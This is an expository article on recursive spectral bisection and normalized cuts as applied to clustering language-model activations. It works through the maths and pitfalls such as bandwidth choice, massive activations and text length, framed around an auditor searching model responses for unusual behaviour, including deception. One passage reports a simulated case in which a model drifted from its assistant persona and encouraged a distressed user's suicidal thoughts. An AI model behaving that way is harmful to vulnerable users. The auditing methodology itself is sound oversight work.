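# Recursive spectral bisection of neural network activations: how the tree of clusters is built and whether its splits are real

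## What the method claims to find

Recursive spectral bisection sorts objects into groups by similarity. It treats the objects as nodes of a graph, links similar ones, cuts the graph in two where the links are weakest, and then cuts each part again in the same way. The result is a tree, with the whole collection at the root and progressively smaller groups along the branches. Engineers first used the method to divide computing work among processors. More recently, in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) applied it to the internal states of neural networks to find groups of AI agents whose states depend on one another.

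The method is appealing for a single network because it might yield a list of the different things the network does, without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for. But it might instead just divide gradual differences at convenient points, and the tree would look much the same.

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a fragment of one) and passes these lists to the next layer. An activation of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so two activations can be close together or far apart. A cluster is, loosely, a group of points surrounded by a sparser region, but there is no generally agreed definition. Von Luxburg (2010) points out in *Clustering stability* that methods for choosing the number of clusters usually implicitly assume a definition of their own.

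Suppose that an auditor has 10,000 responses from one language model and wants to sort them by how the model behaved. Most are probably ordinary help and some are refusals, but a few may be behaviors nobody has thought of, so the auditor starts without labels. For each response, the auditor averages the activations at one middle layer over every token the model wrote, which gives one vector per response. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) average over response tokens in the same way in *The Assistant Axis*, which studies the characters a model can play. Because of the averaging, a response that opens as a refusal and ends in compliance gets a vector somewhere between the two, even if the model was never in a halfway state.

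### Why a tree

Many clustering methods require the number of groups in advance, which the auditor doesn't know. Asking for five groups will probably hide forty strange responses among 10,000 inside a larger group, while asking for five hundred will split ordinary helpful responses into many small groups.

A hierarchical clustering divides the data into groups, then divides those groups into smaller ones, down to single points if necessary. Dasgupta (2015), in *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering*, gives two advantages over a flat list of clusters. The number of clusters doesn't have to be chosen in advance, and the tree shows structure at every level of detail at once. The auditor might find code and conversation at the top, refusals two levels further down, and curt and apologetic refusals below that. Someone who cares only about refusals can stop at the level where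 they first appear.

Recursive bisection produces a tree from any data, and without a stopping rule it keeps splitting until each point is alone. A good score on Dasgupta's measure shows that one tree suits the data better than other trees do, but it can't show that the data had branches. The measure multiplies the weight of each link between two points by the number of points in the smallest branch that contains both, then adds up the results. Lower scores are better, so a tree is penalized for separating similar points near the top. For eight points in a row, each linked to its neighbours with weight 1, a tree that repeatedly halves the row scores 24, while a tree that removes one point at a time from the end scores 35. Halving gives the best possible score, even though the row contains no groups. If every point is instead linked equally strongly to every other, all trees score the same.

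### A method built for sharing out work

The mathematics began with *Algebraic connectivity of graphs* (1973), in which Miroslav Fiedler proposed a measure of how firmly a graph is connected. The measure, which Fiedler named "algebraic connectivity", is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that later writers call the graph Laplacian. It is zero exactly when the graph is already in separate pieces, about 0.1 for ten nodes in a row, and 10 for ten nodes all joined to one another. The paper does not discuss clusters. Fiedler studied eigenvectors in *A property of eigenvectors of nonnegative symmetric matrices* (1975), and the eigenvector that belongs to the second-smallest eigenvalue is now named after Fiedler. It assigns each node a number that determines which side of the cut the node falls on.

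Spectral partitioning became a practical tool around 1990. In *Partitioning Sparse Matrices with Eigenvectors of Graphs*, Pothen, Simon and Liou (1990) wanted to solve large systems of equations on parallel computers. They credit Donath and Hoffman with the first spectral methods for finding cuts. Their graph represents the pattern of non-zero entries in a matrix. They look for a small set of nodes whose removal leaves two nearly equal parts, so that they can give each part to half of the processors without leaving either half idle. To get equal parts, they make their initial cut at the median of the Fiedler vector.

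Barnard and Simon, in *A Parallel Implementation of Multilevel Recursive Spectral Bisection*, apply the same idea to meshes, the networks of small cells into which engineers divide a wing or an engine part for simulation. The method sorts the nodes by the Fiedler vector, cuts the list in half and repeats. In one test, it divides a graph of 15,808 nodes into 128 parts of about 124 nodes each. The number of parts depends on the number of processors, not on the shape of the mesh. *An improved spectral graph partitioning algorithm for mapping parallel computations* describes a variant that makes four or eight parts at each stage, again to suit the machine.

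When the job is to share out work, a good split has balanced sides and few links between them. The sides don't have to be natural groups, so a perfectly uniform mesh is as suitable as any other. In the auditor's data, balancing the sides can conflict with separating natural groups. Suppose 9,000 responses are ordinary help, 1,000 are refusals, and the two groups lie far apart. A cut at the median puts 5,000 responses on each side, so 4,000 ordinary responses end up with the refusals.

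Later users relaxed the requirement for balance. In *Comparative Study of Clustering Techniques for Real-Time Dynamic Model Reduction*, Purvine, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2017) group the generators of a power grid by how their voltage angles swing after a fault. They allow a cut either at the median or at zero, where the two sides can differ greatly in size. This is close to the auditor's use because the nodes are measurements and the links express similarity. But they only want a representative generator from each group for a smaller simulation, and a representative can be useful even if the border of its group is arbitrary.

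### Three things a split might mean

The auditor wants more than a convenient division. Someone who calls a split in the tree real may be making any of three claims.

- There is a gap: few activations lie in the region between the two groups.
- The split returns: with 10,000 fresh responses from the same source, the method draws the border in the same place.
- The network behaves differently, or computes differently, on the two sides.

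It is tempting to let evidence for one of these stand in for the others. Small examples show why that fails.

A split can fall in a gap between groups and match a difference in behaviour, yet not reappear on new data. For example, activations might form four tight groups at the corners of a square: refusals in English, refusals in French, compliant answers in English and compliant answers in French. A single cut can separate refusals from compliant answers or English from French, and if the square is exact, neither cut is better. Von Luxburg's survey opens with a square of this kind, where small sampling differences determine which cut the algorithm makes. Either cut falls in a gap, and the one between refusals and compliant answers also marks a difference in behaviour, but a new sample may produce the other cut.

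von Luxburg would discard a completely unstable clustering, which makes sense for someone choosing between two clusters and four. A bisection tree has no such choice, since its top cut always makes two. Here the instability does little harm, because a second round of cuts arrives at the same four groups by either route. An auditor who threw out every unstable split would lose a true one.

A split can recur reliably without marking a gap in the data or a change in the model's behaviour. Suppose the 10,000 points have no groups and instead fill a long strip evenly, and position along the strip reflects only the length of the user's question, which has no effect on how the model answers. The balanced cut with the lowest total edge weight goes straight across the middle. A fresh sample fills the same strip, so the cut lands in almost the same place.

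The strip illustrates a general result. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David et al., 2006) proves that, for large samples, stability depends on whether the quantity the algorithm minimizes has a single best solution. If it does, the algorithm is stable even when the data contain no clusters. The proofs cover spectral clustering as well as methods based on cluster centres. Finding the same split repeatedly in large samples is therefore weak evidence of groups, though it does show that the border isn't due to chance in which responses the auditor drew.

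A gap can also be real and have no bearing on behaviour. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that in early and middle layers, nearly all of a token's nearest neighbours are the same word. Clustering single-token activations from those layers will therefore largely group them by word. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) finds that activations in Gemma-2-2B group mainly by token type, while those in Llama-3.1-8B group more by meaning.

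Averaging activations over a whole response blurs individual words but doesn't isolate behaviour. Lu and colleagues identified the main directions along which a model's characters differ. Across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, those directions accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably reflects content and syntax, so the auditor's first few splits may well separate responses by subject matter.

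Behaviour can also differ without a gap in the data. Temperature readings taken every tenth of a degree from ten below freezing to ten above have no gap, but water is ice at one end of that range and liquid at the other. A language model can shift gradually too. Lu and colleagues subtract the average activation of a model playing various characters from its average as the default Assistant. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a response's position along it indicates how far the model is in its usual persona. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The model behaved very differently at the start and end of that conversation, but its drift along the axis doesn't show whether responses thin out anywhere in between.

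If behaviour changes steadily along a continuum, any cut across it will produce two groups with different averages. The auditor could cut at the middle or a third of the way along, find more strange responses on one side each time, and take either result as confirmation that the split is real. To show that the border marks a real division, the auditor has to compare responses just either side of it and find that they differ more than equally close responses elsewhere.

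### Modes and continuous variation

A *mode* is a group of activations with a sparsely populated region between it and the rest. A *behavioural mode* is a mode in which the network also behaves or computes differently. *Continuous variation* runs from one extreme to the other with no gap. The vocabulary groups are modes, though probably not behavioural ones for the auditor's purposes. The evenly filled strip and the water readings are both continuous variation, even though something important happens to the water at zero degrees.

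What counts as different behaviour depends on the auditor's question. English and French answers are different, but an auditor looking for deception may not care about that difference. The auditor should decide which differences matter before looking at the tree, because almost any two groups of responses will differ in something.

"Behaves or computes" also covers two things that can vary separately. Berg and colleagues note that agents may act alike because they share training data or a prompt, with no real coupling between them, and that internal organization can change before behaviour visibly changes. Two groups with identical-looking text could therefore come from different computations. An auditor would miss this by reading the responses and would need to intervene inside the network to find it.

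*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) shows how much work it takes to check for gaps and for behaviour separately, even in a simple case. Activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Earlier researchers had interpreted the circle as continuous, with the stretch from Monday to Tuesday perhaps representing the hours between. Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the output changed in seven steps, little near each day and quickly between days. Moving an activation up to halfway towards the next day shifted the model's estimate of the hour of an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction that does encode time of day shifted it by more than an hour.

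That favours seven behavioural modes over a continuous ring, but weekdays are already a discrete concept, which makes them an easy case for finding modes. Gupta and colleagues also caution that researchers don't yet know what causes these flat regions of low sensitivity.

In excerpts of ordinary web text, activations for the same day of the week scattered by 0.65 of the radius of the circle the days form. Neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart, so their clusters overlapped. Gupta and colleagues then put each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removed the contribution of the surrounding text. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. A similarity graph of the raw activations could easily have missed them. An auditor who has 10,000 responses to different prompts, and doesn't yet know which feature to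 vary, can't make this correction because there are no matched versions to average.

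## How one split is made

A split takes a table of activations, with one row per response, and divides the responses into two lists. The method turns the table into a graph, writes the graph as a matrix and sorts the nodes by one of the matrix's eigenvectors. The auditor makes most of the decisions when building the graph, and a poor choice there can create a gap that isn't in the activations or hide one that is.

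### Which activations go in

The auditor first has to choose a layer, and adjacent layers can give different results. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) tests whether activations in five language models cluster by correct answer on multiple-choice questions. It uses the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Each model has a layer where the score is between −0.02 and 0.04, and the score rises sharply at the next layer. The paper singles out these layers because the change is abrupt, so most neighbouring layers probably differ less. Still, an auditor who fixed one layer in advance could pick the one just before the rise and find no clustering by answer.

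The auditor averages activations over a whole response but could use only those at the last token. Averaging often sorts texts better. Over 21 English datasets with known labels, *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) reports a clustering accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B of 45.8% with averaged activations, 33.2% with the last token and 23.4% with an end-of-sequence token. In *Identity as Attractor* (2026), two sets of documents are well separated in Llama 3.1 8B after averaging but show no significant difference at the last token, even when the documents are cut to their first 256 or 512 tokens. However, averaging can obscure a sign of strange behaviour carried by a single token, because an average over 500 tokens gives that token a weight of one in 500.

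In early layers, last-token activations tend to group by word, as those of single tokens do. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found this for whole contexts that end in the same token, so a split might separate responses that end in a full stop from those that end in a question mark.

Some of the available vectors barely vary between inputs. The final states of Mamba models, which process text by updating a running state, are an extreme case. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares these states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, from cats to quantum mechanics. Their average cosine similarity was 0.9999, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The average for averaged token outputs from the same model was 0.453. A cosine graph of the final states would have almost equal weights everywhere, so it would give little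 basis for preferring one split over another.

### A few very large numbers

Many language models produce a few activation values, called massive activations, that are far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the vector for a token with a massive activation points in almost the same direction for every input and keeps its size through the middle layers. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) that the first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its activation depends only on the token itself and is the same for every text that opens with that token.

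Values like these can dominate a similarity measure. Suppose two activations share a value of 100 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, even though they are similar only in that coordinate.

Distances have the same weakness. The average squared distance between two activations is twice their total variance, so a direction that holds 97% of the variance also accounts for 97% of the average squared distance. Shares that large are common. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the share of variance held by the leading direction at the middle layer of ten models, which ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned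 parts. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the leading direction. A similarity graph based on raw distances could just as easily miss a gap outside that direction.

Leaving out the first token helps with some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the leading direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds a similar contrast, with values around 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and peaks of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The auditor averages over response tokens, so it already excludes the first token of the prompt. This probably solves most of the problem for a Llama model but not for a Qwen model.

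When the nodes are single tokens, massive activations can also create a gap. The first tokens form a tight group far from everything else, and the top split may only separate them from the rest. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes how a few very long vectors obscure the structure among the others in maps of activations, and notes that vector length does not affect cosine distance. A shared direction still affects cosine distance, as in the example with the value of 100.

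Later tokens carry weaker traces of position. Ruscio and colleagues studied three models that encode only the distance between tokens, and found that attention still depended on absolute position, mostly within the first 25 tokens. They did not cluster activations, but anyone who clusters tokens should check whether a split merely separates early tokens from late ones.

An oversized coordinate can raise or lower cosine similarity. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction that represents negation in each of four languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity. In Gemma-3-4B, one coordinate accounted for 86% to 93% of their squared length, and setting it to zero lowered the average similarity from 0.960 to 0.643. In Gemma-3-1B, the coordinate was large in some languages and small in others, so setting it to zero raised the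 similarity from 0.540 to 0.642. In Qwen and Llama models, the similarity changed by at most 0.002.

The coordinate was also almost irrelevant to negation. When Nguyen and colleagues used the directions to add or remove a "not" in translations, zeroing the coordinate changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average. Their figures describe differences between averaged activations, so the effect on single responses may be larger or smaller.

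### Centring, scaling and text length

Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation. This leaves the distances between activations unchanged, but it changes their cosine similarities because it removes the direction they all share. Scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate equal weight. This stops an enormous coordinate from dominating, but it also gives a coordinate of pure noise as much weight as the rest. Scaling can also shrink a real gap between two groups, because a large gap along one coordinate increases the standard deviation by which that coordinate is divided.

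*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) standardises every column of its language-model data to mean zero and unit variance, centres every row, and links each point to its nearest neighbours. The data are measurements called susceptibilities rather than activations, so this recipe is only a reasonable starting point for the auditor.

Neither step removes the influence of text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They averaged the activations of DeBERTa-v3, a model that encodes text but doesn't write it, and compared comments cut to the same length. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. After centring, it was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, because the shortest and longest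 versions each occupied a separate region.

This could easily mislead the auditor. If refusals are shorter than other answers, a split by response length will look like a split between refusal and compliance. The size of the effect depends on the model. With mpnet, an encoder trained to compare sentences, Liu and Shu's average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length. A chat model might behave like either encoder.

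*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that problems commonly attributed to length may instead come from averaging over text whose meaning shifts. Liu and Shu's test can't rule that out, because meaning shifts more over the first 150 words of a comment than over the first ten. Whichever explanation is right, the auditor can build a graph from responses of similar length and check whether the split remains, much as Liu and Shu compare comments within five bands of word count.

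### From distances to links

Next, each pair of activations x(i) and x(j) needs a weight w(i, j) that says how alike they are. Weights can't be negative. Cosine similarity can, so the auditor has to adjust it, for example by replacing negative values with zero. A common alternative is the Gaussian similarity:

w(i, j) = exp(−‖x(i) − x(j)‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian similarity between two activations is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If every activation has length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the two, so the similarity depends only on that cosine.

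The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose members of the same group lie 1 apart and members of different groups lie 3 apart. With σ = 1, a link between the groups weighs 0.018 times as much as a link within one. With σ = 10, it weighs 0.96 times as much, so the gap barely shows in the graph. A very small σ makes ordinary scatter look like gaps. With σ = 0.2, a neighbour at distance 0.8 gets 22,000 times the weight of a neighbour at distance 1.2, so the graph consists of small fragments with almost nothing between them.

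One rule of thumb sets σ near the average distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k around log(n) + 1 for n points, or about 10 for 10,000 responses. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) lists several such rules but calls them all "very ad-hoc" and warns that they might not work at all on a given dataset.

The auditor can also discard weak links. A k-nearest-neighbour graph links two points if either is among the k points closest to the other. A radius graph links all pairs of points closer than a fixed distance. Von Luxburg suggests trying the k-nearest-neighbour graph first, because it suits data that are dense in some places and sparse in others, and a badly chosen k tends to do less damage than a badly chosen radius.

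A badly chosen k can still hide a small cluster or create false ones. If 40 of the 10,000 responses are strange in the same way, then with k = 10, each one's nearest neighbours may all be in that group. With k = 100, at least 61 of each response's links must lead outside the group, because it contains only 39 others. If k is too small, the graph can break into disconnected pieces even where the data have no gap, and the method will return those pieces as perfect clusters.

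The type of graph can affect a split more than the sample does, so a split that recurs on every new sample may still depend on the choice of graph. In *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction of the graph*, Maier, von Luxburg and Hein (2011) repeatedly drew 2,000 points from a mixture of three bell-shaped groups and split them in two. Splits of different samples disagreed on at most 0.5% of points when the type of graph was the same. Splits from nearest-neighbour graphs and radius graphs disagreed on 35% of points in one dimension and 49% in two. The most that two splits can disagree is 50%, because the names of the two sides are interchangeable.

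Maier and colleagues trace the disagreement to the role of density. In large samples, the total weight of the links that cross a border depends on the density of points along it, raised to the power 2 for a radius graph and 1 − 1/d for an unweighted nearest-neighbour graph in d dimensions. If one border is a tenth as dense as another of the same size, the links crossing it have a hundredth of the total weight in a radius graph, and about a tenth in a nearest-neighbour graph in many dimensions.

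In one dimension, the power for the nearest-neighbour graph is zero, so the border has no tendency to fall in sparse regions. It follows from their formulas that the best balanced cut is at the median, as long as the density never drops to zero. Activations have many dimensions, so this shouldn't happen unless they lie close to a single line.

### Cut, volume and normalized cut

Berg and colleagues weight their links by mutual information between agents, but the steps from here on work for any graph with non-negative weights. Put the weights in a matrix W, with w(i, j) in row i and column j. The degree d(i) of a node is the sum of its row, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a split of the nodes into A and B,

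cut(A, B) = the sum of w(i, j) over all i in A and j in B

vol(A) = the sum of d(i) over all i in A

Fast algorithms can find the smallest cut, but that cut often detaches a single node. Detaching one node removes only that node's links, while separating two large groups removes every link between them. Suppose that each of the auditor's responses has degree 10, and that links with a total weight of 50 join the 1,000 refusals to the 9,000 ordinary answers. Separating the refusals then means removing a weight of 50, compared with 10 for detaching any one response.

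Shi and Malik, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (2000), dealt with this by comparing the cut with the size of each side:

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

Splitting off a single response now scores slightly more than 1, because all of its link weight crosses the cut. Splitting off the refusals scores 50/10,000 + 50/90,000, or about 0.0056, which is far lower and therefore the better split.

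Ncut can also be interpreted using a random walk, in which a walker moves from node to node, choosing each link with a probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, cut(A, B)/vol(A) is the chance that a walker in A steps into B. Ncut is the sum of this chance and the chance that a walker in B steps into A, so a low value means that a walker tends to stay on one side for a long time.

The normalization puts small groups at a disadvantage. The 40 strange responses have a volume of only 400, so their links to the other 9,960 responses would have to weigh less than about 2.2 in total for the group to score lower than the refusals and be split off first.

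### From cuts to an eigenvector

Finding the lowest Ncut exactly is NP-complete, as a proof in Shi and Malik's paper shows, so there is no known fast method for large graphs. They solve an easier problem instead. Begin by writing a split as a list of numbers. Each node in A gets the value √(vol(B)/vol(A)), and each node in B gets −√(vol(A)/vol(B)). Call the list y and consider the ratio

Q(y) = Σ w(i, j)(y(i) − y(j))² / Σ d(i) y(i)²

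where the upper sum runs over pairs of nodes, counting each pair once. Two nodes on the same side have the same value and add nothing to the upper sum. A link across the split adds its weight times (√(vol(B)/vol(A)) + √(vol(A)/vol(B)))². With V for the total volume, that square simplifies to V²/(vol(A) vol(B)). The lower sum is vol(B) + vol(A), which is V. Dividing one by the other gives

Q(y) = cut(A, B) × V/(vol(A) vol(B)) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

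which is exactly Ncut. The values also balance, in the sense that Σ d(i) y(i) = 0. Finding the best split therefore means minimizing Q over lists that take two values of this special form.

The relaxation drops the two-value requirement and allows any real numbers x(i) that balance. In matrix form, the upper sum is xᵀ(D − W)x and the lower one is xᵀDx. At a minimum the derivative of their ratio is zero, which gives

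(D − W)x = λDx

The matrix D − W is the graph Laplacian, and at every solution Q(x) equals λ. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, but its list has the same value at every node, so it doesn't balance and isn't allowed. The minimum of Q(x) is therefore the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ2, and its list is the Fiedler vector, which gives similar values to strongly linked nodes. Since every genuine split was among the candidates, λ2 can't be higher than the Ncut of any split.

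Fiedler's own measure comes from a variant of the equation, (D − W)x = λx, which corresponds to dividing the cut by the number of nodes on each side instead of the volume. This makes little difference if all the degrees are about equal, but von Luxburg recommends the normalized form where degrees vary widely. Berg and colleagues use a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues as the normalized form. Its eigenvector is the Fiedler vector with each entry multiplied by the square root of the node's degree. The signs stay the same, so cutting at zero gives the same split, but the order of the nodes can change, so cutting at any other value may give a different one.

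### Where to divide the Fiedler vector

The relaxed solution gives each node a number, so the method still needs a threshold to divide the nodes into two sides. The median is a poor threshold for the auditor's data because it forces the two sides to be the same size.

Zero is a better cutoff for groups of unequal size, because the ideal two-valued list changes sign at the border between them. However, zero is closer to the larger group's value. With volumes of 90,000 and 10,000, the ideal values are −1/3 for ordinary answers and 3 for refusals. Real values scatter around these, and an ordinary answer crosses zero if its value is off by a third, while a refusal has to be off by 3. A cut at zero is therefore far more likely to put ordinary answers among the refusals than the reverse.

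Shi and Malik try a series of evenly spaced thresholds and keep the one with the lowest Ncut. Trying every possible threshold takes longer but can't give a worse Ncut than splitting at zero or the median, since both splits are among the candidates.

The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. Von Luxburg describes the "cockroach graphs" of Guattery and Miller, which look like a ladder with the rungs missing from one half, leaving the two rails to stick out as antennae. In a cockroach graph of 400 nodes, cutting off both antennae where they meet the rungs removes two links. The Fiedler vector of the unnormalized Laplacian is positive along one rail and negative along the other, so a cut at zero, which is also the median, separates the rails and removes all 100 rungs. On the positive rail, the values are largest at the tip of the antenna and shrink towards the rungs, so a higher threshold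 can cut off that antenna alone, which removes just one link.

### Six nodes worked by hand

A small example is a graph with two groups of three nodes, in which every pair of nodes is linked. Links within a group have weight 1, and links across groups have weight b, where b is between 0 and 1. Each node has two links inside its group and three to the other group, so its degree is 2 + 3b. Berg and colleagues use the same construction for groups of any equal size.

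Try the list (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1). For a node in the first group, (D − W)x comes to (2 + 3b) − 2 + 3b, which is 6b. Dividing by the degree gives

λ2 = 6b/(2 + 3b)

The other solutions vary inside a group. For x = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the first entry of (D − W)x is (2 + 3b) + 1, so the eigenvalue is 1 + 1/(2 + 3b). There are four independent lists of this kind, all with the same eigenvalue. These four, the constant list and the list that separates the two groups make up the full set of six.

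The cut between the groups removes nine links of weight b, and each side has volume 6 + 9b. The Ncut is therefore 18b/(6 + 9b), which again equals 6b/(2 + 3b), so the relaxation is exact in this symmetric case.

| b | Cut between the groups | Cut around one node | Ncut between the groups (= λ2) | Ncut around one node | Next eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.26 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
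| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Once b is above 1/3, the plain minimum cut detaches a single node, even though the two groups are still there. The true groups have the lowest Ncut for any b below 1, but their advantage shrinks as b grows. At b = 1 there are no groups, and each of the 31 ways to divide six nodes in two has an Ncut of 1.2. All the non-zero eigenvalues are then equal, so any balanced list solves the equation. A computer will still return one of these lists and produce a split from it, but the choice of list depends on details of the software.

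The correct split is fragile when b is just below 1. The eigengap between λ2 and the next eigenvalue is 3(1 − b)/(2 + 3b), which is 1.17 at b = 0.1 and 0.06 at b = 0.9. A theorem by Davis and Kahan, which von Luxburg applies to clustering, bounds how far noise in the matrix can turn the space spanned by the first two eigenvectors. The bound is the size of the noise divided by the eigengap, so for the same noise it is about 18 times larger at b = 0.9 than at b = 0.1.

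The bandwidth alone can move the same data almost from the top of the table to the bottom. If the six nodes are activations that lie 1 apart within groups and 3 apart between them, σ = 1 makes b equal to 0.018 and λ2 equal to 0.05. With σ = 10, b is 0.96 and λ2 is 1.18. (Dividing all the weights by the within-group weight, so that it is 1 as in the table, doesn't change the eigenvalues.)

### What Cheeger's inequality guarantees

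In less symmetric graphs λ2 is usually lower than the best Ncut, and Cheeger's inequality limits how far apart the two can be. It uses the Cheeger cut, which divides the cut by the smaller of the two volumes:

cut(A, B) / min(vol(A), vol(B))

The Ncut of a split is always between one and two times its Cheeger cut. If h is the lowest Cheeger cut of any split of the graph, then

λ2/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ2)

The left-hand side implies that a graph with a large λ2 has no clean split. At b = 0.9 in the six-node example, λ2 is 1.15, so h is at least 0.57. This means that at least 57% of the link weight attached to the smaller side crosses the cut, however the nodes are divided.

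The right-hand side of the inequality means that a graph with a small λ2 has a low Cheeger cut. The standard proof also shows that at least one threshold along the Fiedler vector gives a Cheeger cut of at most √(2λ2). This bound is guaranteed only for the best threshold, which may not be zero or the median. The bound is also loose. If the lowest possible Cheeger cut is 0.01, λ2 can be as high as 0.02, and the inequality then guarantees only a cut of at most 0.2, which is 20 times higher.

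A cut at the best threshold always satisfies Cheeger's bound, but a cut at zero can be worse than the best possible cut by any factor, as the cockroach graphs show. Von Luxburg's tutorial is right about the cut at zero but goes too far in saying that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" on the quality of the relaxed solution compared with the exact one. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) recommends the tutorial but warns that some of its claims about such guarantees are incorrect.

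As with the evenly filled strip, the Cheeger cut can be low where the data has no gap. In a row of 100 nodes, each linked to its neighbours with weight 1, λ2 is about 0.0005 and the Cheeger cut through the middle is 0.01. The inequality also applies only to the graph as built, so it can't distinguish a gap in the data from one created by setting k too low.

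## How repeated splits form a tree, and when they stop

To turn one split into a tree, the method treats each side as a graph of its own and splits it again. Shi and Malik describe the recursion for images, where the nodes are pixels, but the steps are the same for activations:

1. Build the similarity graph of all the points, with weights W.
2. Compute the degrees, the Laplacian and the Fiedler vector.
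3. Try a series of thresholds along the Fiedler vector and keep the split into A and B with the lowest Ncut.
4. Apply the stopping rule to this split. If the split fails, discard it and leave the branch whole, as a leaf of the tree.
5. If the split passes, take the rows and columns of W that belong to A, which drops every link from A to B. Do the same for B, and return to step 2 with each of the two smaller graphs.

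Dropping the links between parts changes the nodes' degrees, so each part needs a new Laplacian. In the six-node example with b = 0.1, every node starts with degree 2.3. After the first split, each group is a triangle whose nodes have degree 2. The first split has an Ncut of 0.26, and the best split of a triangle has 1.5. Any rule that accepts a split at 0.26 and rejects one at 1.5 stops at the true groups.

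The remaining weights keep their old values, so the bandwidth σ that the auditor chose for the whole collection applies in every branch. A bandwidth that works for separating code from conversation may be too wide for separating curt refusals from apologetic ones. The auditor could rebuild the graph inside each branch with a new σ, but then Ncut values from different levels of the tree would no longer be comparable.

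In principle, one calculation could supply several levels of the tree, because the eigenvector with the third-smallest eigenvalue subdivides the first two parts. Shi and Malik recommend repeating the calculation on each part instead. Each eigenvector only approximates a true split, the errors add up, and every eigenvector has to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

### What it costs

Finding all the eigenvectors of a graph with n nodes takes on the order of n³ operations, or a trillion for 10,000 responses. A tree with k leaves needs k − 1 splits, so Purvine and colleagues estimate that the whole recursion takes (k − 1)n³ operations.

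In practice it is far lower, because each split needs only one eigenvector. The Lanczos method finds it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, which is fast if most entries are zero. In Shi and Malik's image experiments, the number of multiplications was typically below √n. If the auditor links each response to its 10 nearest neighbours, W has at most 200,000 non-zero entries, and 100 multiplications take about 20 million operations. The method converges more slowly when the eigengap is small, as von Luxburg notes, so the most doubtful splits tend to take the longest.

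Sampling the links saves more time. Shi and Malik could randomly remove up to 90% of the links in large neighbourhoods without affecting the eigenvectors. Sampling the responses is riskier, because a random 1,000 of the 10,000 would include only about four of the 40 strange ones.

Another shortcut is to avoid storing the similarities. Schwartz, Zhou and colleagues, in *TooManyCells identifies and visualizes relationships of single-cell clades*, present a program that sorts cells by which genes are active in them. If B is the data table with every row scaled to length 1, the matrix of cosine similarities is BBᵀ, so the program can multiply a vector by Bᵀ and then by B without computing BBᵀ. The computation needed to build the whole tree for n cells grows as Jn log n, where J is the average number of active genes per cell.

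The trick suits gene counts better than activations. Gene counts are never negative, so their cosines aren't either. Activations can be negative, and so can their cosines. If those negative cosines are replaced with zero, the matrix no longer equals BBᵀ. Activations also have few zeros to skip. With 4,000 numbers per activation, the two multiplications take 80 million operations for 10,000 responses, only 20% fewer than the 100 million for the full matrix.

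### A ceiling on the normalized cut

The simplest stopping rule accepts a split only if

Ncut(A, B) ≤ τ

for some fixed τ. Shi and Malik use 0.04 for some images and 0.08 for another, and they state that this ceiling directly controls the number of groups. Couairon, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *DiffCut*, divide photographs into objects using the activations of an image-generating network, with a ceiling of 0.5. Raising it gives finer segments.

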